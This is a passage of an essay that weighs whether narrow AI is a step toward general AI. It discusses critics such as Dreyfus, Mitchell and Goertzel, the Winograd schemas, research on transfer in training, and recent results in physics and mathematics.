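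This argument is too broad, because it would also apply to a laptop. A laptop represents everything as strings of 0s and 1s and has a fixed set of basic instructions, but it can run any program that fits in its memory. A fixed representation therefore does not have to limit a machine to one subject. Larson could answer that the laptop gets its range from the people who write its programs. The corresponding question for a language model is how much range it gets from training, and the fact that it uses tokens is not enough to answer that.

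Larson also wrote that if wide AI had escaped the narrowness of earlier systems, there would be a visible path to further progress, and he took GPT-5 as evidence that there was none. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 about a year later count against his view, at least for unfamiliar games.

Rich Heimann, who writes about AI for business leaders, also rejects the continuum. Unlike Reese, who thinks narrow and general AI are two real and different things, Heimann thinks the categories themselves are nonsense. In TechTalks' *The truth about the AI alphabet soup (ANI, AGI, ASI)*, he criticizes the popular list of narrow, general and super AI for suggesting a "false continuum", as if researchers started work at one end and finished at the other. He notes that nobody compares horses to unicorns, and sees no sense in measuring today's technology against something that does not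 exist.

But people often learn from comparing real things with ideals. Engineers judge power stations against a perfect heat engine that no one can build, because the comparison shows how much the stations could improve. General AI is a much vaguer standard, so Heimann has a point about corporate presentations in which general AI explains nothing.

One of Heimann's readers proposed a more practical meaning, that an AI is on the way to being general if its design contains no trick that works in just one domain. Another reader pointed out that researchers do distinguish specialized from general systems, for example in a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Heimann replied that such definitions describe only behavior and so reveal little about intelligence. That would be a serious fault in a theory of the mind, but it doesn't matter to a company that wants to know whether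 one system can do both its accounts and its translations, because that is a question about behavior.

Heimann also cites the ugly duckling theorem, which states that if every possible property counts equally, a duckling and a swan have exactly as much in common as two swans. Any classification therefore depends on deciding which properties matter. He uses the theorem against the three categories, but it is just as much of a problem for the claim that narrow and general AI are unrelated. Someone who studies neural networks may consider a chess engine and a language model closely related, while someone who needs a letter translated may see little connection between them.

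### What experts have said

Reese has claimed that most experts agree with him. He told Foerch that he asks his podcast guests whether narrow AI evolves into general intelligence, and estimated that "60 percent" say it does not and that general AI is a different technology. He concluded only that the two "could be" vastly unrelated.

He gave the figure from memory, without keeping a count. He invited the guests himself, so they were not a random sample of AI researchers. Even a random sample of a hundred would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the real share could have been close to half. The interview was about a book he published in 2018, two years before GPT-3.

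The way he put the question may also have affected the answers. He told Cox that he thought the technologies were unrelated, then asked whether Cox agreed. The percentages also obscure partial agreement like Cox's, which does not obviously belong with either the 60% or the 40%.

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey in which most of the AI experts believed that deep learning alone would not be enough to reach general AI, according to Brodsky's *Beyond big models*. The survey is better evidence of expert opinion than one host's memory of his guests, but experts can think that larger neural networks will not be sufficient for general AI without thinking that they are irrelevant to it.

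Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and past president of the association, is an example. She told Brodsky that models that could solve mathematical olympiad problems still failed at simple arithmetic, and that they needed to understand, not just predict. But the remedy she described keeps the language model, which would propose an answer for a symbolic program to check. Someone with this view would side with the majority in the survey and still disagree with Reese, because half of the system would be the technology he considers unrelated to general intelligence.

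## The first-step fallacy and the problem of common sense

Someone can accept that narrow and general AI have a great deal in common, as Rossi does, and still doubt that improving narrow systems will ever produce a general one. On this view, it is a mistake to treat any success on a limited task as progress toward general intelligence, a mistake usually called the first-step fallacy. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes his comparison in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), and Cox used a similar one about a mountain.

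### Climbing toward the moon

Mount Everest is 8,849 meters high and the moon is about 384,400 kilometers away, so a climber at the summit has covered roughly 0.002% of the distance. Every meter climbed is progress by that measure. A chart of the climber's height would rise day after day without showing that the climb has to end at the summit.

The height a method reaches at first is also a poor guide to which method will work. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuel rocket rose only about 12 meters in 1926. A monkey could have climbed higher in many trees, but rockets eventually reached the moon.

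The charge of a first-step fallacy holds only if the method has a ceiling below the goal and the measure of progress doesn't reveal it. Without such a ceiling, even a tiny first step is progress towards the goal. Nobody has measured the ceiling of a method for building AI, so critics have to infer one from places where progress has stalled or from an ability that the method seems unable to provide.

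### Bar-Hillel and Hubert Dreyfus

According to Mitchell, the term "first-step fallacy" comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. In 1960 he wrote that fast progress in the field's first year had convinced many of his colleagues that a working system was "just around the corner". They had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

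Suppose that good translation requires solving 100 problems, of which 90 take a week each and 10 take ten years each. After 90 weeks, researchers could truthfully report that they had solved 90% of the problems, though they would have done less than 2% of the work, because the count doesn't measure how hard the remaining problems are. The goal is still reachable in this example, since the same researchers would finish in about a century.

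Stuart Dreyfus's brother Hubert, a philosopher, quoted Bar-Hillel's account in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He extended the criticism to the whole of AI. One of his targets was an anthology by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who placed existing programs at the low end of a "continuum of intelligence" and wrote that nobody had found evidence of an insurmountable hurdle between those programs and human intelligence. They took the continuum from Paul Armer, who accepted that machines might have an upper limit but saw no evidence that they were close to it.

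Dreyfus answered by rewriting their words for a fifteenth-century alchemist. In his version, the alchemist has made modest changes to base metals, and nobody has proved that he will never find the philosopher's stone, which would turn any element into any other. But alchemy could never have turned lead into gold, because that takes nuclear reactions. The parody shows that the absence of a known obstacle is not evidence that a method can reach its goal. It does not show that AI faced an obstacle, which Dreyfus argued from the field's record.

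In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960 the chess program he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus thought such programs were failing because there are four different kinds of intelligent activity, and that success with one kind is little evidence of success with another.

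| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | Prospects for digital computers, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation; mazes solved by trial and error | Good |
| Everyday activity without exact rules | Translating language in context; riddles; recognizing varied and distorted patterns | None |
| Simple formal systems | Checkers; tic-tac-toe; proofs in simple logic | Good |
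| Complex formal systems | Chess; Go; complicated planning problems | Slight |

He concluded that the areas of intelligent activity were "discontinuous" and that the boundary "is near".

Dreyfus was right to distrust Simon's timetable, since the chess prediction took 40 years to come true. But he underestimated what digital computers could do. Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, beat him at chess in 1967, and computers now play chess and Go better than any human and translate ordinary language in context. Seymour Papert (1968), an AI researcher at MIT, accused Dreyfus of fallacies in turn, in a reply subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies".

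In Dreyfus's defense, today's translation systems are neural networks trained on data, whereas the programs he criticized in 1965 mostly followed rules that people had written. He even allowed for such a change when he compared AI to alchemy, pointing out that people did get gold from lead once they changed methods. But he had placed the limit on digital computers as such, and expected everyday activities to require an entirely different sort of machine. Programs with handwritten rules may well have had a limit about where he suggested, but digital computers have since passed it. Anyone who says that AI is nearing a limit today needs to specify whether it applies to language models, all neural networks or all computers.

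Stalled progress is also ambiguous evidence. In the preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger noted that Dreyfus saw slow progress as a sign of "impenetrable barriers". Progress could also be slow because the problems are enormously difficult but solvable, and researchers in the middle of a slow decade can't tell which explanation is right.

### The "broad chasm" of 2016

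The US government's National Science and Technology Council took a position close to Dreyfus's in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council wrote that "a broad chasm" seemed to lie between the narrow AI of the time and general AI, which it considered a much harder problem. It added that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had "made little headway over many decades of research". In a footnote, the council described the first-step fallacy without naming it, calling it "tempting but incorrect" to extrapolate from a machine's ability to do one task to much broader and deeper abilities.

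The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". The cover letter called its arrival "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before late 2036, and half of that period has now passed. The forecast fits poorly with a survey the council cited, in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance by 2040, only four years after the date in the letter. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reproduces this passage.

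The National Science and Technology Council explained the chasm between narrow and general AI by saying that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could generalize a single solution. That was a reasonable description of AI in 2016, but it fits less well now that Leela and most leading general-purpose models share one type of network. This removes the council's main reason for believing in the chasm, though it doesn't prove that anyone has crossed it.

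Researchers at the government's workshops expected general AI to develop in different ways, according to another passage that MIRI quotes. Some expected narrow systems to broaden gradually, and suggested as a milestone a housecleaning robot that could do the full range of routine chores as well as a person. Others expected separate methods to merge into one that could do the work of several. A third group thought general AI would require solving specific technical problems, most often transfer learning. The charge of a first-step fallacy applies mainly to gradual broadening. Someone who expects general AI to come from a breakthrough in transfer learning already assumes that continuing to broaden narrow systems will not be enough.

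### Mitchell's version

Mitchell revived the charge in 2021 to help explain why AI research keeps cycling between optimism and disappointment. She blamed four fallacies. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. The others are the beliefs that what is easy for people is easy for machines, that words such as "learn" and "understand" accurately describe what programs do, and that intelligence is all in the brain.

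She gave three examples of systems presented as first steps. People had hailed Deep Blue as "the first step of an AI revolution", IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems, a new era of computing", and GPT-3 was described as a "step toward general intelligence". She then quoted Hubert Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy, under which "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress".

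The GPT-3 announcement is the best example of the three because only it clearly describes a path to general AI. A revolution in AI or a new era of computing need not end in general intelligence, so the phrases about Deep Blue and Watson are ordinary publicity unless one reads more into them. Even if someone made the GPT-3 claim just because the system was impressive, it could still be true, since a bad argument can have a correct conclusion. To show that GPT-3 was not a step toward general AI, Mitchell would need evidence that its method has a limit short of it.

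She was more cautious in a talk at a Santa Fe Institute workshop in March 2021. According to the summary in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), she argued that a chess computer's intelligence may differ significantly from the kind people use in everyday life, and that advances in one may not apply to the other. This claim is easier to defend than calling the continuum a fallacy, but it leaves open whether there is a ceiling.

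### Why critics named common sense as the ceiling

For both Mitchell and Hubert Dreyfus, the obstacle was common sense. Mitchell describes it as people's vast knowledge of the world and their ability to use that knowledge to recognize situations and predict what will happen. It includes what infants seem to grasp about space, time, causes, objects and other people.

Bar-Hillel's best-known example, from 1960, is the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. The pen must be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A dictionary lists both meanings but doesn't help a program choose between them. Bar-Hillel thought that a translation program would need something like an encyclopedia of everyday facts, and that supplying one was hopeless.

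A lack of common sense could plausibly limit AI's progress because so many tasks require common sense and people rarely notice using it. In the 1980s, companies built expert systems, programs made of rules written by specialists. According to Mitchell, these often failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on knowledge they were not conscious of and so had left out of the rules. Improving the rules for a specialty such as medicine would not have supplied this missing knowledge.

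Chess requires almost no knowledge of the everyday world, so a chess program without common sense can keep improving until it beats everyone. If common sense is beyond the methods of narrow AI, measures like chess ratings would not show that limit.

### How AI systems passed the Winograd schemas

Researchers needed a test that a machine could not do well on without common sense. The AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed one in 2010 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the original example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A second version replaces "feared" with "advocated".

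In the first version "they" means the councilmen, and in the second it means the demonstrators. The versions differ by only one word, so grammar alone cannot determine who "they" refers to. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this, and the test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A simple rule such as "pick the nearest noun" is therefore right only half the time on average, while people score around 95%.

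Progress was slow at first and then very fast, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. At a competition in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% on a related set of 60 pronoun problems. The first better-than-chance score on the original schemas was 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5%. By November, another team had reached 90.1% with RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further on similar sentences.

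Several researchers had warned that this might happen without any general progress. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to develop the challenge, now agree with him. In their paper with Kocijan and colleagues, they conclude that the test was natural for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense.

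Part of the problem was that some of the test sentences could be solved by word association. In one, a tree falls in a storm and crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program can answer "the roof" because people often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set, or 13.6%, had easy associations like this. A program that solved only those and guessed the rest would score about 57%. These associations alone could account for a score like the one from 2018, but not for a score of 90%.

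Kocijan and colleagues also cite a 2021 study whose researchers attributed the high scores to lenient scoring, less obvious clues, and knowledge leaked from the training data. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. This is the best evidence that the passes overstated what the models could do. But the study focused on models trained specially for the task, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the later successes of models without such training.

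Their deeper objection is that success on the schemas may not transfer to other tasks. Another famous schema is about a trophy that does not fit in a suitcase because it is too large. Knowing that large things do not fit into small containers also helps a person pour milk into a bottle or a robot load a van, but a model with special training might use this fact only to interpret pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues therefore doubt that the passes were even progress toward reliable common sense, which is the first-step objection again.

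The passes also create a difficulty for anyone who thinks a lack of common sense puts a ceiling on AI. If a machine can do a task without common sense, then lacking it is no barrier to that task, and the same is true of every other task a machine learns to do. General AI in the usual sense requires the intellectual range of a person, so a ceiling has to show up as tasks that the machine can't do. Kocijan and colleagues named some weak areas, including robots that understood little of their surroundings and video systems that often couldn't interpret much of what was happening. Those failures were good evidence about the AI of 2022, but anyone who claims that the ceiling is permanent would have to predict that they will persist.

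Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. General-purpose models now do both routinely. That is much stronger evidence than a score on a pronoun test, because a trick that works on one kind of sentence would not help with most of the instructions people give.

### Replies to Mitchell

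An early reply, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, disputed Mitchell's examples. It argued that even chess research had carried over to other problems, because the same methods worked wherever a program could search a tree of possible moves. It credited this transfer for DeepMind's quick move from AlphaGo to MuZero, which plays several different games. This is real transfer between research projects, but only within one class of problems, so it would not have surprised Dreyfus.

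The reviewer also thought GPT-3 was much closer to general intelligence than chess programs were, and gave rough numbers. If chess-like tasks are one in 100,000 of the things a general intelligence should be able to do, a chess program is 0.001% of the way there. The reviewer put GPT-3 at 1%. Going from 0.001% to 1% is a 1,000-fold increase, while going from 1% to 100% is only a 100-fold increase, so GPT-3 was past the halfway point in orders of magnitude.

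These percentages are guesses, and the argument would fail even if they were exact. Everest is about 49,000 times as high as a single 18-centimeter stair, and the moon is about 43,000 times as far away as Everest is high. Measured in orders of magnitude from that stair, a climber on the summit is more than halfway to the moon. Changing the scale makes the remaining distance look smaller but doesn't show whether the method can cover it.

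The reviewer nevertheless accepted that the first-step fallacy "is real". Researchers tend to fit their methods too closely to particular tasks, and then assume steady progress when they should expect diminishing returns. This is a milder criticism than Mitchell's, because progress can slow and still reach its goal.

Another reader in 2021 gave a better answer, arguing that GPT-3's few-shot learning, its ability to pick up a task from a few examples, made it misguided to deny that the model was a step toward general intelligence. This argument concerns how the model learns rather than how close it is to general intelligence. If narrow AI is limited because every new task needs its own large training set, a system that needs only a few examples has begun to escape that limit. The same reader agreed with Mitchell that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such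 as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little.

In the slides for a 2022 talk, also called *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell listed few-shot learning among the major open challenges, along with generalization, transparency and bias, and common sense. She considered forming concepts and making analogies the most important open problems in AI. She also asked how anyone could assess progress toward general AI. This is the right question for both sides, because the charge of a first-step fallacy depends on a measure of progress that doesn't show an approach's limits.

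The ARC-AGI puzzles, which require abstraction from a few examples, are a partial test of the problems she stressed. The near-perfect scores of 2026 are good evidence that AI had not reached its limit on this kind of abstraction when she spoke, but weaker evidence about common sense, because the puzzles' colored grids involve very little of the everyday world.

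## What general-purpose models show about the path from narrow to general

The two objections lead to different expectations about AI after 2019. If narrow and general AI are unrelated technologies, the methods behind narrow systems should have helped little in building one system for many different tasks. If those methods have a limit, as critics of the first-step fallacy suspect, progress should have slowed as developers approached it. Comparing a 2019 image classifier with a 2026 agent shows how much developers kept and what they had to add.

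### From classifier to agent

A typical classifier in 2019 chose from a fixed list of answers. In ImageNet, the best-known training set, people had sorted about 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. A network trained on them scored each category for a given photograph, and training adjusted its weights to raise the score of the right one. To add a category, or to have the network count the dogs in a picture, developers had to collect new labels and retrain at least part of it.

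Language models keep most of this procedure in pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. The model still scores a fixed list of answers, but the list contains every token that could come next in a text, and the right answer is the one that did. Nobody has to write labels, so developers can now use trillions of words on almost every subject. Predicting the next word also takes many skills. A model needs some French to continue "The French word for cheese is" and some arithmetic to continue "48 plus 76 is". Because the input and output are both text, a user can set a new task just by describing it.

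These parts came from narrow systems too. Speech recognizers and phone keyboards already used small language models to guess the next word, and researchers at Google designed the transformer in 2017 for translation. General-purpose models developed from these narrow language programs. This history partly supports the critics, because no amount of improvement in image classifiers would have produced a chatbot. But narrow and general-purpose systems are hard to call unrelated, since developers built general-purpose models from parts of narrow ones.

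GPT-3 made few-shot learning widely known in 2020. In few-shot learning, a user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, followed by a new case, and the model continues the pattern without changes to its weights. GPT-3 had almost the same design as OpenAI's previous model but was over 100 times as large. In OpenAI's tests, it got 34% of three-digit additions right without examples and 80% with them. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of these problems and found only 17, so the model was not simply recalling answers.

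Even with examples, GPT-3 got only 9% of five-digit additions right, so it was not adding the way a calculator does. The examples may also have helped it recognize a task it had already practiced in pretraining, since the web contains many sums. Few-shot learning was a step toward Reese's 10,001st task, but it was weak evidence that a model could learn a truly unfamiliar task.

In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, to play Atari games, caption photographs, chat, and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato had only 1.2 billion weights and used the same ones for every task. DeepMind converted words, pieces of images, button presses and arm movements into tokens, then trained Gato to predict the next token, as in a language model. Much of the training data was recordings of other AI systems, many of them specialists in a single task. On more than 450 of its 604 tasks, Gato reached at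 least half of the expert's score.

Narrow systems directly helped produce a broader one. But a system can do many tasks without transferring skill between them. When DeepMind trained Gato further on tasks it had held back, the earlier training helped with some of them but not with the Atari game Boxing.

Later models also learned through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a typical setup in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. At each step, a model made 16 attempts at each of 512 mathematics problems, writing out its reasoning, and a program checked the final answers. The update then made the model more likely to produce the reasoning that had led to right answers. Narrow game-playing systems had already learned in a similar way. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing only against itself, as Sublime (2024) recounts in *The AI Race*. A language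 model produces words instead of game moves, so it can be trained this way on any subject where a program can check the answers.

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes better use of old ones. Cheng and colleagues found signs of both. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, training raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on a single attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the model solved 27 of the 30 problems before training and 25 after it. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the model could rarely do at first, the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after training.

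The other major addition was tools. The agents that Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested on physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*, for example, could search for a relevant paper, write a program to solve its equations, run it and read the results. The tools are mostly ordinary narrow software. The imagined collection of 198 translation programs still needed something to choose which ones to run. In an agent, the general-purpose model chooses which tools to run, and it can also write new programs.

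Developers never had to discard the neural networks of 2019. This is strong evidence against the claim that the technologies are unrelated, at least for broad AI. It is weaker evidence against a ceiling, because a critic can reply that developers kept making progress by adding something new whenever the old method slowed.

### How far training transfers

A finished general-purpose model has been trained on nearly every subject, so its scores cannot show how much it carries over from one subject to another. To measure that, researchers have to control the training. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train four copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each on 5,000 problems from one of four domains. The logic domain had problems about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzle domain had 36 other types of problem. The table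 shows how much each copy improved on each test, in percentage points.

| Training problems | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Every kind of training improved every score, which would be impossible for a set of separate narrow programs. However, logic training improved mathematics scores almost as much as mathematics training did, even though logic problems are unlikely to teach algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that practice on any kind of problem helped it use what it knew. They think logic and puzzles were rarer in pretraining, which would explain why large gains on those tests required direct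 practice.

Some of the gains on the science test may reflect little improvement in science itself. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%, but the model started at about 10%, probably because it failed to give a usable answer to many questions. After mathematics training it scored 19.6%, still below the level of guessing, so it may have become better at completing an answer without learning any physics or chemistry.

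Training on one subject can also reduce performance on another. A copy trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4%. Training on mathematics first and then science gave a science score of 40.8%. But training on mathematics, science and logic together gave a logic score of 95.4%, compared with 88.1% for training on logic alone.

The training method also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen3-14B to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to mathematics problems, and trained another on the same problems with reinforcement learning. Both improved greatly at mathematics. Imitation lowered the model's score on a programming test from 29.7% to 21.9% and its score on a test of following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%. Reinforcement learning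 raised the programming score to 40.6% and left the instruction-following score almost unchanged at 70.0%.

Cheng and colleagues used mathematics problems from the same source but added a second model, Google's Gemma 3. Their results show that reinforcement learning does not reliably transfer. On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Scores for using software tools, for example, fell from 30.9% to 22.7% in Qwen but rose from 43.3% to 52.6% in Gemma. Both models got worse at following instructions. Imitation still did more harm, cutting Gemma's score on one programming test from 30.5% to 8.9%.

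In mathematics, training seems to transfer better between problems that share a reasoning approach than between problems that share a topic. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares the two kinds of training. A problem about prime numbers and one about polygons, for example, might both require dividing the possibilities into cases. Training on problems with the same approach as the test problems worked better in all 40 comparisons across five models, even though the problems on the same topic were worded more like the test problems. The models had apparently learned something more abstract than the associations that misled the captioning system Cox described. But the experiments used only specially constructed mathematics problems.

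In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that training on standalone programs improved programming but lowered mathematics scores by an average of 14.38%. Many developers believe that training on code improves reasoning in general. The study compared models trained from scratch on about ten trillion tokens. One version of the training data included the programs, and the other replaced them with more of everything else. The drop in mathematics scores was negligible for simple word problems and severe for olympiad problems. In a similar comparison, including mathematics raised scores on a set of programming contests by 37.11% but lowered scores by 17.30% on a test of reasoning about what short programs do.

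The total amount of training stayed the same, so the code displaced other material. The lower scores therefore do not mean that learning to program damages a model's mathematics. Zhao and colleagues also kept documents that mix code with explanations, and they think these documents account for some of the benefits that others had credited to code. When they replaced some of the ordinary mathematics with more structured worked solutions, mathematics scores rose by 17.56% and programming scores fell by only about 1%.

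Two studies of small models found more mixed results. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) found that training on code helped mathematics more than training on mathematics helped code. It measured how well models predicted sample texts rather than whether they solved problems, which may partly explain why its results differ from those of Zhao and colleagues. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that as the share of code in their training data rose, models with one billion weights did worse at everyday physical reasoning and somewhat better at social reasoning. This is weak evidence because the comparison covered only three shares of code.

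Transfer in these experiments is too unreliable to explain by itself the breadth of general-purpose models. Developers seem to get much of that breadth by training models on nearly everything, so it is still unclear how well a model can do work that its training did not cover.

### Unpublished physics and a new proof

Problems with no published answer are a better test of this than ordinary exams. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 of them from specialists in 11 areas of theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while experts in neighboring specialties would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

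One of the problems closely resembles a published paper's calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime, but is set in four dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, used the paper's formulas for five dimensions and got the wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly. One of the paper's authors had needed about a day to adapt the original calculation.

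This is more than looking up an answer, but it is only modestly novel. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because they extend existing results with known techniques. Until recently, some would have been suitable first projects for new researchers. As of October 2026, Chandra and colleagues knew of no notable breakthrough by an autonomous agent in theoretical physics. In their experience, agents asked to invent problems concentrate on uninteresting details. They also found agents poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, though they acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.

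New proofs can involve more originality, but they are evidence about general-purpose models only if such a model produced them. In the clearest case, OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a general-purpose reasoning model had solved the unit distance problem. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, given it software to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem in particular. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning. That training may still have included a great deal of mathematics practice.

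Later results are harder to use as evidence. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from October 2026, attributes a large batch of results to an "internal frontier model" but does not describe its training. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the batch contained 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in 11. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the model used for the Navier–Stokes problem only as advanced and not available to the public. Scientific American reported that the proof followed a method similar to one that two mathematicians were already using. OpenAI denies their account of where its proof came from, but the dispute makes the model's contribution harder to judge.

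Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946. If someone places n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better:

pairs ≈ n^(1 + C ÷ log log n)

Here C is a constant, and the extra part of the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that this holds for every arrangement. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

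Erdős's grid is based on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more unit distances. It then proved that suitable systems exist, using tools from algebraic number theory that were well known to specialists. That these tools could answer a question about points on a plane was a great surprise. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a simpler and somewhat more general version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

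### Vast scope or general ability?

In 2023 Goertzel argued that such models can look general without being so, and called them "closed-scope" AI. In his view, a language model can do only tasks that the internet has examples of, and not even all of those. Its scope can be far broader than any one person's abilities, but it is still limited by what people knew when the developer collected the data. He thought human intelligence was more open-ended, because people learned to do much of the work now described on the internet only in the last 100 years.

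Some of the physics results fit this explanation. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that leading models have memorized much of the research literature. A longer list of tasks that models can do would not refute Goertzel either, because it could just mean a larger closed scope.

To distinguish generality from vast scope, researchers need tasks very unlike anything in a system's training. A system with a closed scope should fail at such a task, even one that people find easy, while a general system should be able to learn it with some practice. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are a test of this kind. The best agents now do well on them, although developers know roughly what sort of game to expect.

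The unit distance proof tests a different part of Goertzel's claim. Nobody had disproved the conjecture before the model did, so its abilities clearly extend beyond answers that people already had. But Goertzel defines scope by tasks, not answers, and the internet contains a huge number of proofs that combine known theorems, so he could say that the model did a familiar kind of task unusually well.

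This defense makes Goertzel's theory harder to test. If proving any theorem counts as one familiar task, then most of what human mathematicians do is also closed-scope work, since they too rely heavily on existing tools. The number theorist Arul Shankar, whom OpenAI quotes, thinks the proof shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" when he asked himself whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem. To make a definite prediction about future models, Goertzel would have to specify what they will keep failing at, such as founding a new field of mathematics.

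In 2023, Goertzel named some weaknesses of language models and blamed many of them on the models' basic design. The weaknesses included a limited capacity for complex multi-step reasoning and a lack of fundamental creativity. His judgment covered models that used outside tools, such as Wolfram Alpha for calculation, as long as the language model controlled the system. GPT-6 Astra with its tools appears to belong to the same class, and it now carries out long calculations about as well as specialists. Goertzel excluded future models with radically new designs or learning methods, and he might argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning is such a method. But developers used it to train the same kind of network, so the basic design did not impose the limit on reasoning that he thought it did. Whether the design limits creativity is still in dispute.

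For a cleaner test, developers could take his example of the last 100 years literally by training a model only on text from before 1926, giving it the results of later experiments, and seeing whether it could develop the theories that physicists later developed. Success would be strong evidence of open-ended ability, but failure might only reflect a lack of training data, because much less text survives from before 1926 than a modern model trains on.

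Sublime argues on other grounds that deep neural networks are a poor basis for general AI. He expects a general AI to do a wide range of intellectual tasks, adapt to new ones, be creative, have common sense, and remember past problems so that it does not repeat its mistakes. He cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II. It beat leading players after the equivalent of 200 years of play, but at first it could play only one of the game's three races and could not adapt to unfamiliar maps, which even weak human players handle without trouble.

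AlphaStar shows that training a neural network on one game can produce a very narrow system, but not that neural networks can't support broader ones. The agents that play unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 are also based on neural networks. Sublime's family tree of AI puts modern game-playing systems, image generators and language models on the same branch, and he argues that they share the limits of their common technology. But to the extent that language models are a step toward general AI, that common technology is also evidence against Reese's claim that narrow and general AI are unrelated.

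Memory is the criterion on Sublime's list that today's agents meet least well. An agent's weights normally stay the same while it works. It can save notes in files, as Frieder's contest entry for ARC-AGI-3 did, but a physicist who spends a year on a problem usually gains better judgment as well as notes. An agent that kept improving at an unfamiliar kind of work through practice, without retraining by its developer, would be better evidence of generality than another solved problem.

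### The neural-symbolic forecast

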